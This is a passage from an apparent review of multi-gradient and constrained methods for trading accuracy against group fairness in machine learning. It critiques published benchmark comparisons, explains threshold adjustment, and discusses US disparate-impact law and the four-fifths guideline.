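In the earlier example, with L = ½(x − 2)², U = ½x² and a limit of 0.02 on U, MGDA stays at x = 1.5, but FERERO moves the model to x = 0.2, where it meets the limit. But if training starts at x = 0.1, FERERO with ordinary Pareto dominance stays there with a loss of 1.805, because lowering the loss would raise unfairness. A constrained solver would continue to x = 0.2, where the loss is 1.62.

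The user can fix this by changing what counts as an improvement. For instance, FERERO can require L + 2U and 2L + U to fall instead of L and U. Either objective may then rise by up to half as much as the other falls. At x = 0.1, both sums fall as x increases, so the model moves right until it reaches the limit.

Chen and colleagues measure error by combining the squared length of the direction with the violation of the KKT conditions, including any breach of the limits. They prove, without assuming convexity, that the average of this error over T steps is at most proportional to 1/T, plus an error from solving each step's problem approximately. They also give a version that needs less computation because it updates the multipliers once per step, and a sampled version with a rate of 1/√T. They develop these two versions for equality constraints, so the results for them do not cover a limit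 such as U ≤ ε.

One FERERO experiment trained a speech recogniser with a fixed difference between its losses on Chinese and English, which is a constraint on two groups' losses, though the method was not tested on a standard fairness dataset. Compared with a weighted sum, the word error rate fell from 6.8% to 5.4% for English and from 5.9% to 4.9% for Chinese, so the gap narrowed without levelling down.

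*PMGDA* (Zhang, Lin and Zhang, 2024) lets the user specify a region of the front, such as an error below 20% with a gap between 2 and 5 points. If the model is outside the region, a correction step moves it closer while limiting any increase in the objectives. Once the model satisfies the preference, a prediction step lowers every objective without changing the preference function to first order. The convergence argument applies when the correction restores the preference exactly, which is difficult to ensure for a neural network. Zhang, Lin and Zhang also report that several earlier preference methods work poorly with more than two or three objectives.

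### Many intersecting groups

Checking race and sex separately can hide discrimination against Black women. *APFEx* (Adaptive Pareto Front Explorer; Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) therefore treats every combination of sensitive attribute values as a group. Five attributes with two values each make 32 groups and 496 pairs. The method averages the absolute gaps over all pairs, so there are still only two objectives.

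Averaging can hide the harm that the method is meant to detect. If 31 groups have the same acceptance rate and one group's rate is 32 points lower, only 31 of the 496 pairs of groups have a gap, so the average gap is 2 points.

APFEx switches between three kinds of step. The first is an MGDA step, rescaled to a fixed length. The second gives more weight to objectives that are improving slowly. Each objective's weight is proportional to exp(−τρᵢ), where ρᵢ is the fraction by which objective i fell in the last step and τ is a constant. With τ = 10, if the loss has just fallen by 10% and unfairness has not changed, the weights are 0.27 on the loss and 0.73 on unfairness. The third, used when progress stops, weights the objectives randomly.

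Random weights can move a model along the front, but not towards a chosen trade-off. Despite its name, the algorithm returns a single model. Mondal and colleagues prove that the smallest ‖d‖ in T steps is at most proportional to 1/√T. They assume that the objectives are smooth and satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which a gradient can vanish only at that objective's minimum. The theorem does not cover their proposed fairness loss where these assumptions fail. The loss has a kink wherever a gap is zero, and one of their surrogates is flat outside a band around the threshold, so its gradient can vanish while a gap remains.

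### Models that take the preference as an input

A developer can also train one network for many trade-offs. *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees* (2024) adapts a method called You Only Train Once (YOTO), which gives the network the weight λ as an input alongside the applicant's details. Special layers use λ to rescale and shift the network's internal features. Training minimises L + λU over a range of λ, and the user can then trace the trade-offs by changing λ.

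An earlier proof shows that, with enough capacity, this network performs as well as a separate network trained for each λ. But those separate networks minimise weighted sums, so even a perfect single network would miss the same parts of a bulging front. The 2024 paper also warns that the estimated curve may differ from the true one.

*You Only Debias Once* (2025) similarly samples the trade-off weight during training and lets the user choose it later. The model needs people's group membership only during training, whereas the threshold-adjustment methods the paper compares it with also need it when making decisions. With either method, changing the policy after deployment does not require retraining.

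### Repeating the constrained problem

To trace the front with constraints, a developer first minimises the loss alone and records the unfairness of the result. That value is the largest limit on unfairness worth trying. The developer then solves the constrained problem for evenly spaced limits from zero to that value. In their comparison, Liu and Vicente used 1,500 limits for artificial data and 100 for real data.

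If the solver finds a global optimum for each limit, this sweep has a coverage guarantee that the gradient methods above lack. For any Pareto-optimal model, let ε be the lowest limit in the sweep that is at least as high as the model's unfairness. The model satisfies this limit, so the solution for ε has no higher loss, and its unfairness exceeds the model's by at most the spacing between limits. For example, if unfairness ranges from 0 to 0.2 and the limits are 0.01 apart, 21 solutions are enough to come within 0.01 of every Pareto-optimal model's unfairness without increasing the loss. This does not require convexity, but nobody can guarantee global optima for a neural network.

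In *Fair machine learning through constrained stochastic optimization and an ϵ-constraint method*, Curtis, Liu and Robinson (2024) designed a stochastic solver for large datasets that minimises the loss under a limit on unfairness. Running the solver with different limits produces a front. They tested the solver on predictions of income and reoffending.

Even an exact solution may break the intended limit if the surrogate is inaccurate. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) uses bounded surrogates that can approximate the real measure as closely as the developer wants. If the surrogate is accurate enough, a small value rules out a large gap, which a small covariance does not. But the resulting problem is non-convex, so the solver may stop at a local solution.

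Each fairness measure can have its own limit, but the number of combinations grows quickly as measures are added. Trying ten limits per measure means solving 100 optimization problems for two measures and 10 billion for ten. A developer can avoid this by applying the same limit to every measure and varying only that number, but this leaves out trade-offs between the measures.

| Method | What the user specifies | Training runs | Guarantee | Several groups or measures |
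|---|---|---|---|---|
| PF-SMG | no preference | one long run with many branches | none for the whole front | needs far more models, or merged objectives |
| PB-PDO | a preference for each objective | one per target; ten gave a front | none beyond plain PDO | the ratios may be unreachable |
| CPT | a ratio of two losses | one per ratio | none | adds the gaps together |
| APFEx | no target on the front | one per model | one stationary model, under strong assumptions | averages the gaps |
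| FERERO | limits or ratios | one per setting | a KKT point | one constraint per measure |
| YOTO | a range of weights | one | matches weighted sums, with enough capacity | needs more weights as inputs |
| Sweep over ε | a range and spacing of limits | one per limit | covers the front if solutions are exact | a larger grid, or one common limit |

### Measuring the quality of a front

Comparing these methods requires a way to score a set of models. Suppose one method finds loan models A, C and E from the earlier example, and another finds B and D. Neither set contains a model that dominates another in the same set. With the error rate as the loss, their values are:

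| Method | Models as (error, gap) | Purity | Largest hole | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A (0.14, 0.18), C (0.18, 0.11), E (0.21, 0.05) | 1/3 | 0.07 | 0.0095 |
| Second | B (0.16, 0.09), D (0.21, 0.02) | 1 | 0.09 | 0.0127 |

Purity is the share of a method's models that remain nondominated among the models from all the methods. B dominates C and D dominates E, so only one of the first method's three models remains nondominated. A method's purity depends on which other methods are in the comparison, and it would be perfect without them.

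Spread measures how well the models cover the front. Liu and Vicente use two versions, Γ and Δ, and lower values are better for both. Γ is the largest hole between neighbouring values on any objective, after adding the two ends of the pooled front. For the second method, the largest hole is between B's gap of 0.09 and A's gap of 0.18. Δ measures how uneven the holes are and how far the models stop short of the ends. Spread alone is a poor guide, because the first method has the better Γ even though two of its three models are dominated.

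Hypervolume combines quality and coverage. The researcher picks a reference point that is worse than all the models and measures the area (or volume, with more objectives) that the models dominate up to that point. The table's reference point has an error of 0.25 and a gap of 0.20. The second method's area is 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.04 × 0.18 = 0.0127.

The reference point affects how much each part of the front counts. Adding A to the second method's set would increase its hypervolume by only 0.0004 with a reference gap of 0.20, but by 0.0024 with a gap of 0.30. Du and colleagues chose a reference point that favours fairness because they found the fairness loss harder to reduce. Chen and colleagues used the worst results from models trained on a single task, so hypervolumes from the two papers are not comparable.

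## Do multi-gradient methods produce better models than their rivals?

Published experiments do not show that multi-gradient methods produce better models than their rivals. They have beaten several constrained methods, but often in comparisons that put the constrained methods at a disadvantage. Two simpler approaches, weighted sums and threshold adjustment, have often done as well or better when researchers included them.

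Most of the experiments use the same two datasets, Adult and COMPAS. Adult contains 45,222 census records after cleaning, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. A model that gives everyone the same answer has no fairness gap, so a useful method must at least beat its accuracy. In the versions of the datasets that Liu and Vicente used, that accuracy is 75.2% on Adult and 53% on COMPAS.

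### PF-SMG against repeated constrained training

Liu and Vicente (2022) compared PF-SMG with Zafar's constrained problem, which they solved for a series of constraint limits. They trained logistic regression on 60% of the Adult dataset and tested it on 30%. With gender as the sensitive attribute, PF-SMG's front ran from the most accurate model to one with almost no demographic parity gap, which was about 1.5 percentage points less accurate and made roughly 200 more mistakes among the 13,600 people in the test set. Training on equal numbers of men and women did not reduce the trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity.

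With gender as the sensitive attribute, PF-SMG's front was ahead of the constrained one on the plotted data split. With race, each method was ahead on parts of the front. A larger comparison used 40 training sets, half artificial and half from the Adult dataset. The constrained models had slightly better purity, meaning that PF-SMG's models were a little more likely to be dominated. PF-SMG's fronts had better spread and hypervolume, and it took less computing time per nondominated model.

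These results are hard to interpret because Liu and Vicente removed 70–80% of the constrained models for being dominated. Let v(ε) be the lowest loss achievable when unfairness is limited to ε. If the loss and the constraint are convex, v is convex too, and since it never rises as ε grows, it must keep falling until it reaches its minimum. It reaches that minimum at the unfairness of the unconstrained model, which is about where the limits in this experiment stopped. Exact solutions for tighter limits would therefore have less unfairness and higher loss, and none would dominate another. The dominated models must have come from errors in the solver.

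The solver's errors could have been tiny. If 1,500 limits divide a loss range of 0.015, neighbouring models differ by only 0.00001 on average, so a solver that misses the optimum by slightly more than that will produce many dominated models that are almost as good as the exact ones. But removing them increases the computing time per remaining model. If only 20–30% of the runs yield a nondominated model, each one takes three to five times as long as it would with an exact solver. Removing the dominated models also leaves gaps in the Pareto front, which worsens the spread. A better solver might therefore have removed much of PF-SMG's advantage.

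On COMPAS, Liu and Vicente had no rival method to compare with theirs. Their equal opportunity surrogate is non-convex, and they report that the constrained method produced no reasonable trade-offs. The convex-concave methods that Zafar's group had already proposed for such constraints would have been more suitable rivals. Liu and Vicente also trained and tested on the same 5,278 people, so the results do not show how the models would perform on new defendants.

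Adding objectives did provide useful information about whether fairness goals conflict. On Adult, reducing the gap between men and women did not conflict with reducing the gaps between races. On COMPAS, one model minimised the surrogates for both demographic parity and equal opportunity, although the two conflicted slightly at intermediate levels of accuracy.

### PDO against FERM and the reductions method

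Kamani and colleagues (2021) compared PDO with the constrained method FERM and the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. All three methods trained linear support vector machines. The table gives accuracy and the equal opportunity gap on test data, in percentage points, with the variation between runs where the paper reports it.

| Method | Adult, gender: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS, sex: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS, race: accuracy | Gap |
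|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2 | 26.2 | 60.4 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 2.7 | 60.4 ± 0.6 | 26.4 ± 2.7 |
| FERM | 79.4 | 1.7 | 51.3 ± 4.9 | 9.3 ± 7.2 | 58.6 ± 1.9 | 8.8 ± 6.5 |
| Reductions | 77.5 | 3.4 ± 1.7 | 58.1 ± 0.5 | 3.8 ± 2.3 | 58.3 ± 0.9 | 2.6 ± 2.1 |
| PDO | 79.7 | 0.2 ± 0.3 | 58.7 ± 2.2 | 3.5 ± 2.9 | 60.3 ± 1.2 | 0.8 ± 0.9 |

On average, PDO beats both rivals on both measures in all three tests, but the margins are not always meaningful. On COMPAS by sex, the ranges for PDO and the reductions method overlap almost completely. On Adult, PDO leads FERM by 0.3 points in accuracy and 1.5 points in the gap. If the test set held a third of the data, it would include about 550 high-income women, and the share of them that a model identifies would have a margin of error of about 4 points.

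FERM's accuracy of 51.3% on COMPAS by sex suggests that something went wrong with that baseline, because predicting that nobody will reoffend would be more accurate. The results for ordinary training are also identical for sex and race, to four decimal places. The accuracy could be the same, but the gap between men and women is very unlikely to match the gap between black and white defendants so closely, so one pair of figures was probably copied by mistake.

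Kamani and colleagues tested the reductions method using only its grid search, which trains one classifier for each of 100 fixed multipliers and is therefore a weighted-sum method. They did not test the main algorithm, which produces a randomised classifier with guarantees on error and unfairness.

They also compared whole fronts, and almost every model from the reductions method was dominated by one from PB-PDO. But they trained 200 classifiers with the reductions method, while PB-PDO's candidates included models from every stage of ten training runs. If those runs produced many more than 200 models, PB-PDO would probably have the better front even if the two methods were equally good.

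PDO's gain in fairness on Adult also came with some loss for the people equal opportunity is meant to protect, because it identified a smaller share of high earners overall than ordinary training did. Kamani and colleagues regard this as offset by fewer false positives, but those do not help a qualified applicant whom the model now rejects.

### Newer constrained solvers

The constrained methods in these comparisons date from 2015 to 2018. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* implements three newer ones for the first time: Stochastic Ghost, SSL-ALM and the stochastic switching subgradient method. They are the only algorithms in its review that accept both inequality constraints and constraints estimated from samples.

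Stochastic Ghost looks for a step that lowers the loss while bringing the model closer to meeting the limits, and relaxes the limits whenever no step could meet them. Estimating this step from one batch causes the same kind of bias as in SMG. The method corrects for this by drawing a batch of random size and comparing the step calculated from the whole batch with those calculated from its two halves.

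The benchmark tests these algorithms on recent US census data, with constraints that keep each group's average loss close to the mean of the group losses. The benchmark paper also notes that no existing algorithm has convergence guarantees for constrained training in this general setting, where the loss and constraints are estimated from samples and are neither convex nor smooth. Constrained training of neural networks therefore has no theoretical advantage here to offset poor experimental results, and the older comparisons provide little evidence of how well the newer solvers perform.

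### Chebyshev training against an adversary

Wei and Niethammer (2021) compared the Chebyshev method with adversarial training. The Chebyshev method is a scalarisation, not a multi-gradient method, but it is the main multi-objective alternative to weighted sums. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict a person's group from the first network's prediction, and the first is trained to prevent this. Wei and Niethammer trained 1,500 networks with each method, using 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data, and counted how many were nondominated on test data.

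| Dataset | Chebyshev | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 44 | 13 |
| Adult, race | 33 | 9 |
| COMPAS, race | 89 | 27 |

A high count does not necessarily indicate quality, because a method would score 1 if one of its networks were better than all its others on both objectives. The count also uses the causal fairness measure that the Chebyshev networks were trained to reduce, while the adversarial method does not target any particular measure.

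The adversarial networks also had far less training. On Adult, each Chebyshev network made 500 passes through the training data, which is about 8,000 steps. The adversarial classifier made two passes and then took one step in each of 200 rounds, which is about 230 steps. We therefore cannot tell from this experiment which approach is better when both networks are fully trained. The experiment also leaves out an ordinary weighted sum, although Wei and Niethammer's main argument is that Chebyshev scalarisation is better than weighted sums.

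Even with the Chebyshev method, at least 94% of the networks in each test were dominated. Wei and Niethammer attribute this mainly to imperfect optimisation, and add that many different weights led to nearly identical networks. A developer who uses the method therefore cannot expect the full coverage that the theory predicts.

### APFEx and the problem of zero gaps

Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared APFEx with Padh's MAMO-fair and other methods on five datasets, repeating each experiment ten times. When they trained APFEx on every combination of sensitive attributes, it eliminated the fairness gap on four of the datasets.

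| Dataset | Ordinary training | Three versions of APFEx with no gap |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.3% | 76.0%, 76.0%, 76.1% |
| COMPAS | 65.1% | 45.8%, 45.8%, 54.2% |
| German Credit | 77.2% | 68.5%, 68.5%, 68.5% |
| Heart Disease | 82.2% | 42.4%, 42.4%, 57.6% |

On COMPAS, 45.8% and 54.2% add up to 100%, and so do 42.4% and 57.6% on Heart Disease. Each pair also has identical standard deviations. This would happen if one version answered "yes" for everyone and another answered "no". On Adult, about 76% of the people in the uncleaned dataset that Mondal used have low incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about as often as APFEx. The zero gaps therefore probably come from models that ignore their inputs. Some of these models are not Pareto optimal, since giving everyone the opposite answer would be more accurate and would leave the gap at zero.

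CelebA, the fifth dataset, gives a more useful result. The task is to recognise whether a person in a photograph is smiling, with gender and hair colour as the sensitive attributes. A model trained in the ordinary way was 85.9% accurate, with gaps of about 20 points in both demographic parity and equal opportunity. The best version of APFEx was 84.9% accurate, with gaps of 2.5 and 0.6 points, and MAMO-fair was 84.2% accurate, with gaps of 3.4 and 0.7 points. Both methods removed most of the gap with a small loss of accuracy. The two methods' gaps may not be directly comparable, because Mondal and colleagues use the same label for gaps between combined groups and gaps on separate attributes.

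MAMO-fair also did well in one of the tests on Adult. When trained for equal opportunity on the first sensitive attribute, it cut the equal-opportunity gap from 46.9 to 3.5 points and lowered accuracy from 83.3% to 82.6%. SearchFair, which tunes the strength of a fairness penalty, was more accurate, at 84.0%, but left a larger gap of 17.8 points, so neither method dominated the other. MAMO-fair was much less reliable on the second attribute. Its accuracy averaged 66.9% with a standard deviation of 23 points, so some of the ten runs must have failed badly.

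Other entries in the results look like mistakes. SearchFair on the second attribute has the same results on four datasets as another rival, which is based on reject-option classification. One version of MAMO-fair is 11% accurate on German Credit, where reversing every answer would make it 89% accurate. Mondal and colleagues also left out threshold adjustment because it does not build fairness into training. That is reasonable for a study of training methods, but a bank choosing between methods would want the comparison.

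### Tuned weighted sums

Du and colleagues (2025) included a weighted sum in their tests of CPT. They trained language classifiers to detect toxic comments in the Jigsaw dataset, where the groups are races, and to identify people's occupations in BiasBios, where the groups are genders. For each method, they measured the hypervolume of six models on test data:

| Method | Jigsaw | BiasBios |
|---|---|---|
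| Weighted sum | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| MGDA from different starting points | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Pareto multi-task learning | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Exact Pareto optimisation | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| CPT | 0.73 | 0.54 |

Pareto multi-task learning and exact Pareto optimisation are earlier methods for steering a model towards a preferred trade-off. By hypervolume, every multi-gradient method beats the weighted sum. But Du and colleagues calculated hypervolume from the classification loss and the fairness loss, which are surrogates. They also report accuracy and the real gap, measured as the sum of each group's differences from the overall true and false positive rates. These give a different picture. On Jigsaw, the results are:

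| Target ratio of fairness loss to classification loss | Weighted sum: accuracy | Gap | CPT: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 74.8% | 7.40 | 73.2% | 7.86 |
| 3:2 | 74.4% | 6.70 | 72.5% | 5.28 |
| 1:1 | 74.4% | 5.86 | 72.1% | 3.47 |
| 2:3 | 74.2% | 5.13 | 71.4% | 2.81 |
| 1:2 | 74.1% | 5.14 | 70.8% | 2.58 |
| 1:3 | 50.8% | 0.11 | 69.8% | 2.55 |

The weighted sum is better where accuracy matters most, and its models dominate the first two from CPT. None of its models matches CPT's other four, which have gaps between 2.5 and 3.5. Between the last two settings, its accuracy falls from 74.1% to 50.8%, little better than guessing. Theory predicts such a jump when the front bulges outwards. Choosing at random between the weighted-sum models at 2:3 and 1:3 would not match CPT either. At a gap of 3.47, this random choice would be about 66.5% accurate, compared with 72.1% for CPT. However,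 Du and colleagues tried only six settings, and weights between the last two might have produced models comparable to CPT's.

Plain MGDA did badly on Jigsaw. Its six models were between 70.8% and 72.0% accurate, with gaps of at least 8.20, so each of the first five weighted-sum models beats all of them on both measures. Yet MGDA has the higher hypervolume, so the ranking depends on whether one compares the surrogates or the quantities they stand for.

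On BiasBios, CPT has almost twice the hypervolume of the weighted sum. But a single weighted-sum model, with 90.6% accuracy and a gap of 7.38, dominates four of CPT's six models. The other two have smaller gaps, of 6.95 and 4.25, but are only 81.0% and 75.8% accurate. The weighted sum is clearly the better choice here unless someone would give up a lot of accuracy for fairness.

Evidence from multi-task learning also favours simple sums. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues trained networks on the equally weighted sum of all the task losses (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). With standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques, this matched or beat more complex multi-task optimisers on popular supervised and reinforcement learning problems. Their analysis suggests that many of the complex optimisers work partly as regularisers, which reduce overfitting.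 If so, a multi-gradient method can beat a poorly regularised weighted sum by reducing overfitting rather than by resolving conflicts between objectives.

These results apply only indirectly to fairness. In multi-task learning, the goal is usually one network that performs well on all its tasks, and one set of loss weights can be enough to find it. A developer who wants to see the whole trade-off between accuracy and fairness needs many models, and weighted sums cannot find those on non-convex parts of the trade-off curve. Still, the results of Kurin and colleagues mean that every comparison should include a tuned and regularised weighted sum. A developer can also try roughly two sets of loss weights in the time that one MGDA run with two objectives takes.

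### Adjusting the thresholds

The simplest rival, postprocessing, leaves training unchanged. The developer trains an ordinary model to estimate each person's probability of a positive outcome, then sets a different acceptance threshold for each group. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that a simple version of postprocessing matched or dominated every other fairness method they evaluated, on a variety of datasets.

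Wilms and Heitz (2026) explain why this approach is so hard to beat. They prove that, for a wide range of fairness scores, every Pareto-optimal decision rule applies a group-specific threshold to the true probability of a positive outcome. The proof considers all possible decision rules, including random ones and those that use group membership.

The argument is easiest to follow for accuracy and demographic parity. Suppose a bank accepts an applicant with a 40% chance of repaying and refuses another from the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping the two decisions leaves the group's acceptance rate unchanged and raises the expected number of correct decisions from 0.7 to 1.3, so the original rule was not Pareto optimal. The bank can keep swapping until everyone it accepts in a group is more likely to repay than everyone it refuses, which is a threshold rule.

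The same reasoning shows how far to move each threshold. Accepting someone with probability p instead of refusing them adds 2p − 1 to the expected number of correct decisions, so the most accurate threshold is 0.5. Take Adult, where an ordinary model predicts high incomes more often for men. Lowering the women's threshold to t_w costs 1 − 2t_w correct decisions for the next woman the model accepts, and narrows the gap by 1/n_w, where n_w is the number of women. Raising the men's threshold to t_m costs 2t_m − 1 for the next man it rejects, and narrows the gap by 1/n_m. The total cost is lowest when both changes cost the same per unit of gap:

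n_w(1 − 2t_w) = n_m(2t_m − 1)

Adult has 30,527 men and 14,695 women, so the women's threshold should move about twice as far as the men's. If the men's threshold rises to 0.55, the women's should fall to about 0.40. A developer with accurate probabilities can trace the whole front by moving the two thresholds in this way, without training another model.

### When the best threshold is an upper limit

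For some fairness scores, the best rule for a group is to accept only the people below a threshold. Wilms and Heitz give an example that could describe a medical treatment. The treatment is worth 1 to a patient with the disease and, because of side effects, −1 to a patient without it. The decision-maker gains 1 for treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one. Unfairness is the difference in average benefit between the two groups.

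In their artificial population, the decision-maker gains most by treating everyone whose probability of disease is above a third. To reduce the gap between groups with the least loss of gain, the decision-maker first treats more healthy people in the better-off group, until everyone in that group is treated. To bring the gap below 0.18, the decision-maker then starts to withhold treatment from the members of that group who are most likely to be sick. These rules are Pareto optimal for the decision-maker's gain and the gap, but they are a severe form of levelling down. Any method that finds the true Pareto front for these objectives will find them, whether it uses thresholds, constraints or multiple gradients.

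### Thresholds against PF-SMG

Wilms and Heitz also compared threshold adjustment with PF-SMG on Adult. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on 5,000 people, without gender as an input, and evaluated 10,000 pairs of thresholds on the other 40,222. They ran PF-SMG with Liu and Vicente's code and the same data split. The front from the adjusted thresholds clearly dominated PF-SMG's.

Part of the difference could arise because only the threshold method uses gender when it makes decisions. But PF-SMG was also less accurate at the most accurate end of the front, where access to gender cannot explain the gap because the best threshold is 0.5 for both men and women. Wilms and Heitz attribute this gap to limitations of PF-SMG.

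Other explanations are possible. Liu and Vicente tuned PF-SMG's step sizes and batch sizes for a training set of about 27,000 people, and Wilms and Heitz reused them with 5,000. Wilms and Heitz also picked the nondominated threshold pairs on the test data, which favours their own method. This advantage is probably small, since the margin of error on accuracy with 40,222 people is about 0.4 points. They offer as further evidence that PF-SMG's acceptance rate rises gradually with the probability estimated by their own logistic regression, instead of jumping at a threshold. But any model that ranks people slightly differently would produce a gradual rise, even if it were just as accurate.

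At a gap of 0.05, PF-SMG had in effect learned different thresholds for men and women, although gender was not an input to its decisions. It could do so because other details in the records are correlated with gender. Where the law forbids a bank to apply separate thresholds openly, the bank can still use a multi-gradient or constrained method that leaves group membership out of the inputs. Wilms and Heitz ask whether the law should treat such methods differently from explicit threshold adjustment if they lead to similar decisions.

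Threshold adjustment has other limits. The theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are correct, and a threshold cannot fix a model that ranks the members of one group badly. The theorem also covers only one fairness score at a time, so it does not apply to equalised odds, which requires two rates to match. Cruz and Hardt cite earlier work by Woodworth and others that gives examples of loss functions and predictors for which postprocessing is not optimal.

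### Small datasets and lucky models

Several of the test sets are too small to show which method is better. Mondal and colleagues tested on 15% of the 303 records in Heart Disease, or about 45 people. With so few, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is 12 points, and a gap between groups defined by age and sex may depend on two or three patients. For German Credit, the test set has 150 people and the margin is about 7 points. Ten random splits reduce the noise, but they all draw on the same small dataset.

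The popular datasets may also be poor tests of fairness. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms* quotes a 2023 study by Han and colleagues, which found that "not all widely used fairness datasets stably exhibit fairness issues". If the gap on a dataset appears in some splits and not in others, a method can seem to have removed the gap when it was absent from that split by chance.

Choosing the nondominated models on test data makes a front look better than it is. Wei and Niethammer's COMPAS data, for example, has 6,172 people, and each random split puts half of them in the test set. If a fixed model classifies 67% of all 6,172 correctly, its accuracy would vary between halves with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. Over 100 halves, its best score would be about 1.5 points above its real accuracy. Pooling the results of all the splits and keeping only the nondominated ones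 favors models that were tested on lucky splits. The distortion is as large as the entire loss of accuracy from fairness that Liu and Vicente measured on Adult.

Researchers can avoid this by choosing the front on validation data and then reporting how those models perform on a separate test set. Some of the chosen models will then dominate others on the test set, so the plotted front will look less tidy.

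Differences between the underlying models can also be mistaken for differences between fairness methods. In Mondal's results on German Credit, SearchFair reaches 91.5% accuracy on the first attribute, while ordinary training without a fairness requirement reaches 77.2%. A fairness requirement cannot raise the best achievable training accuracy, and it is unlikely to raise test accuracy by 14 points, so SearchFair probably started from a different kind of model. To isolate the effect of the fairness method, a researcher would need to give every method the same model and tuning budget, and also adjust the ordinary model's thresholds.

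Few of the studies report how much a front changes from one training run to the next. Du and colleagues used four random seeds but give hypervolumes without error bars, so CPT's lead of 0.01 over exact Pareto optimisation on both datasets could be noise. Kamani and colleagues report the variation between runs but not the number of runs. A front can shift in both accuracy and fairness, so an error bar on only one is not enough. Plotting the fronts from several seeds on one graph would show whether two methods really differ.

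## Is fairness a requirement or one value to be weighed against accuracy?

Experiments can measure how much accuracy a model loses when the gap between groups is narrowed, but they cannot settle whether a bank or an employer may keep a wider gap to avoid that loss. People who regard fairness as a requirement think it may not do so once the gap exceeds some limit. Others regard fairness as one value among several, so their answer depends on how much accuracy would be lost. A fairness constraint fits the first view, while weighted sums and choices from the Pareto front fit the second.

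The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a similar distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Respect for rights can be a goal, pursued by keeping the total number of violations low, or rights can be side constraints, which restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal. A large benefit elsewhere doesn't justify breaking a side constraint.

A fairness constraint makes fairness a requirement, but it ignores differences in fairness among models that meet the limit. In the loan example, a bank that limits the gap to 0.10 would reject a model with a gap of 0.11 however accurate it was, as defenders of a requirement want. But the bank would also replace model B, whose gap is 0.09, with a model that has a gap of 0.10 and makes one fewer mistake, even though few people believe that unfairness begins to matter at exactly 0.10.

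The comparison with rights is also imperfect because rights usually belong to individuals, while a gap is a difference between group averages. A bank can keep the gap within the limit and still refuse a qualified applicant.

### The case for a limit

People who consider fairness a requirement often appeal to civil rights law. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the US rules on disparate impact, which cover practices that look neutral but exclude one group more than another. Burrows, a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, calls these rules a "foundational civil rights protection" and says they test whether a screening device measures what the job requires. On this view, a qualified worker has a claim against an unfair barrier, and an employer can't defend the barrier by saying that its software is convenient.

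A limit set in advance also prevents a developer from fitting the standard to the result. A bank that has already trained model A, with its gap of 0.18, might declare any gap below 0.20 acceptable. It could not do so if it had published a limit of 0.10 beforehand.

Outsiders can check a fairness constraint more easily than Pareto optimality. An auditor who has the model's decisions and each applicant's group can calculate each group's acceptance rate without knowing how the developer trained the model. To confirm that the model is Pareto optimal, the auditor would have to rule out every better model the developer could have used. A critic can show that a model is not Pareto optimal by producing one that dominates it, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the model is optimal.

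### The four-fifths guideline

The best-known numerical limit in US employment law is the 80% rule of thumb for acceptance rates, known as the four-fifths guideline. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, comparing each group with the one selected at the highest rate. For two groups, a developer could write this as a constraint:

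lower rate − 0.8 × higher rate ≥ 0

The guideline is less rigid. Suppose an employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 84%, but chance could not plausibly explain the difference, so the agencies may still find adverse impact. If another employer selects five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is only 60%, but the samples are too small to show much. The agencies usually look at the whole hiring process before its parts, so a screening model with a ratio of 67% might escape scrutiny if later interviews evened out the selection rates.

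A ratio below 80% does not by itself make a practice unlawful. The employer can defend the practice by validating it, which normally means showing that it predicts or measures job performance. Predictive accuracy can therefore justify a disparity, so the guideline is not an absolute requirement. A developer who trains under a hard 80% constraint may reject lawful models and accept unlawful ones.

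### A legal test that resembles dominance

The legal search for less discriminatory alternatives comes close to a test for dominated models. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out how a claim proceeds under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
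2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose the five loan models screened job applicants instead, and accuracy were the employer's only concern. A worker could use the third step against the dominated models, C and E. Model A would be harder to challenge because model B, which has half of A's gap, is two percentage points less accurate and therefore not equally effective.

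The Uniform Guidelines are more demanding because they direct employers to choose the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". Two procedures whose accuracy differs by two points could arguably meet that standard. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, rejects that latitude. It counts cost as part of effectiveness and would side with the employer whenever the comparison is reasonably debatable. With 1,000 test applicants, each model's accuracy has a margin of error of about two points, so many comparisons would be debatable.

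### The guideline's standing in December 2026

The guideline appears to remain in force, but probably not for long. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional but noted that they were still in effect. It argued that liability for unequal effects alone pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It also argued that an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and that the guidelines' validation requirements go far beyond this.

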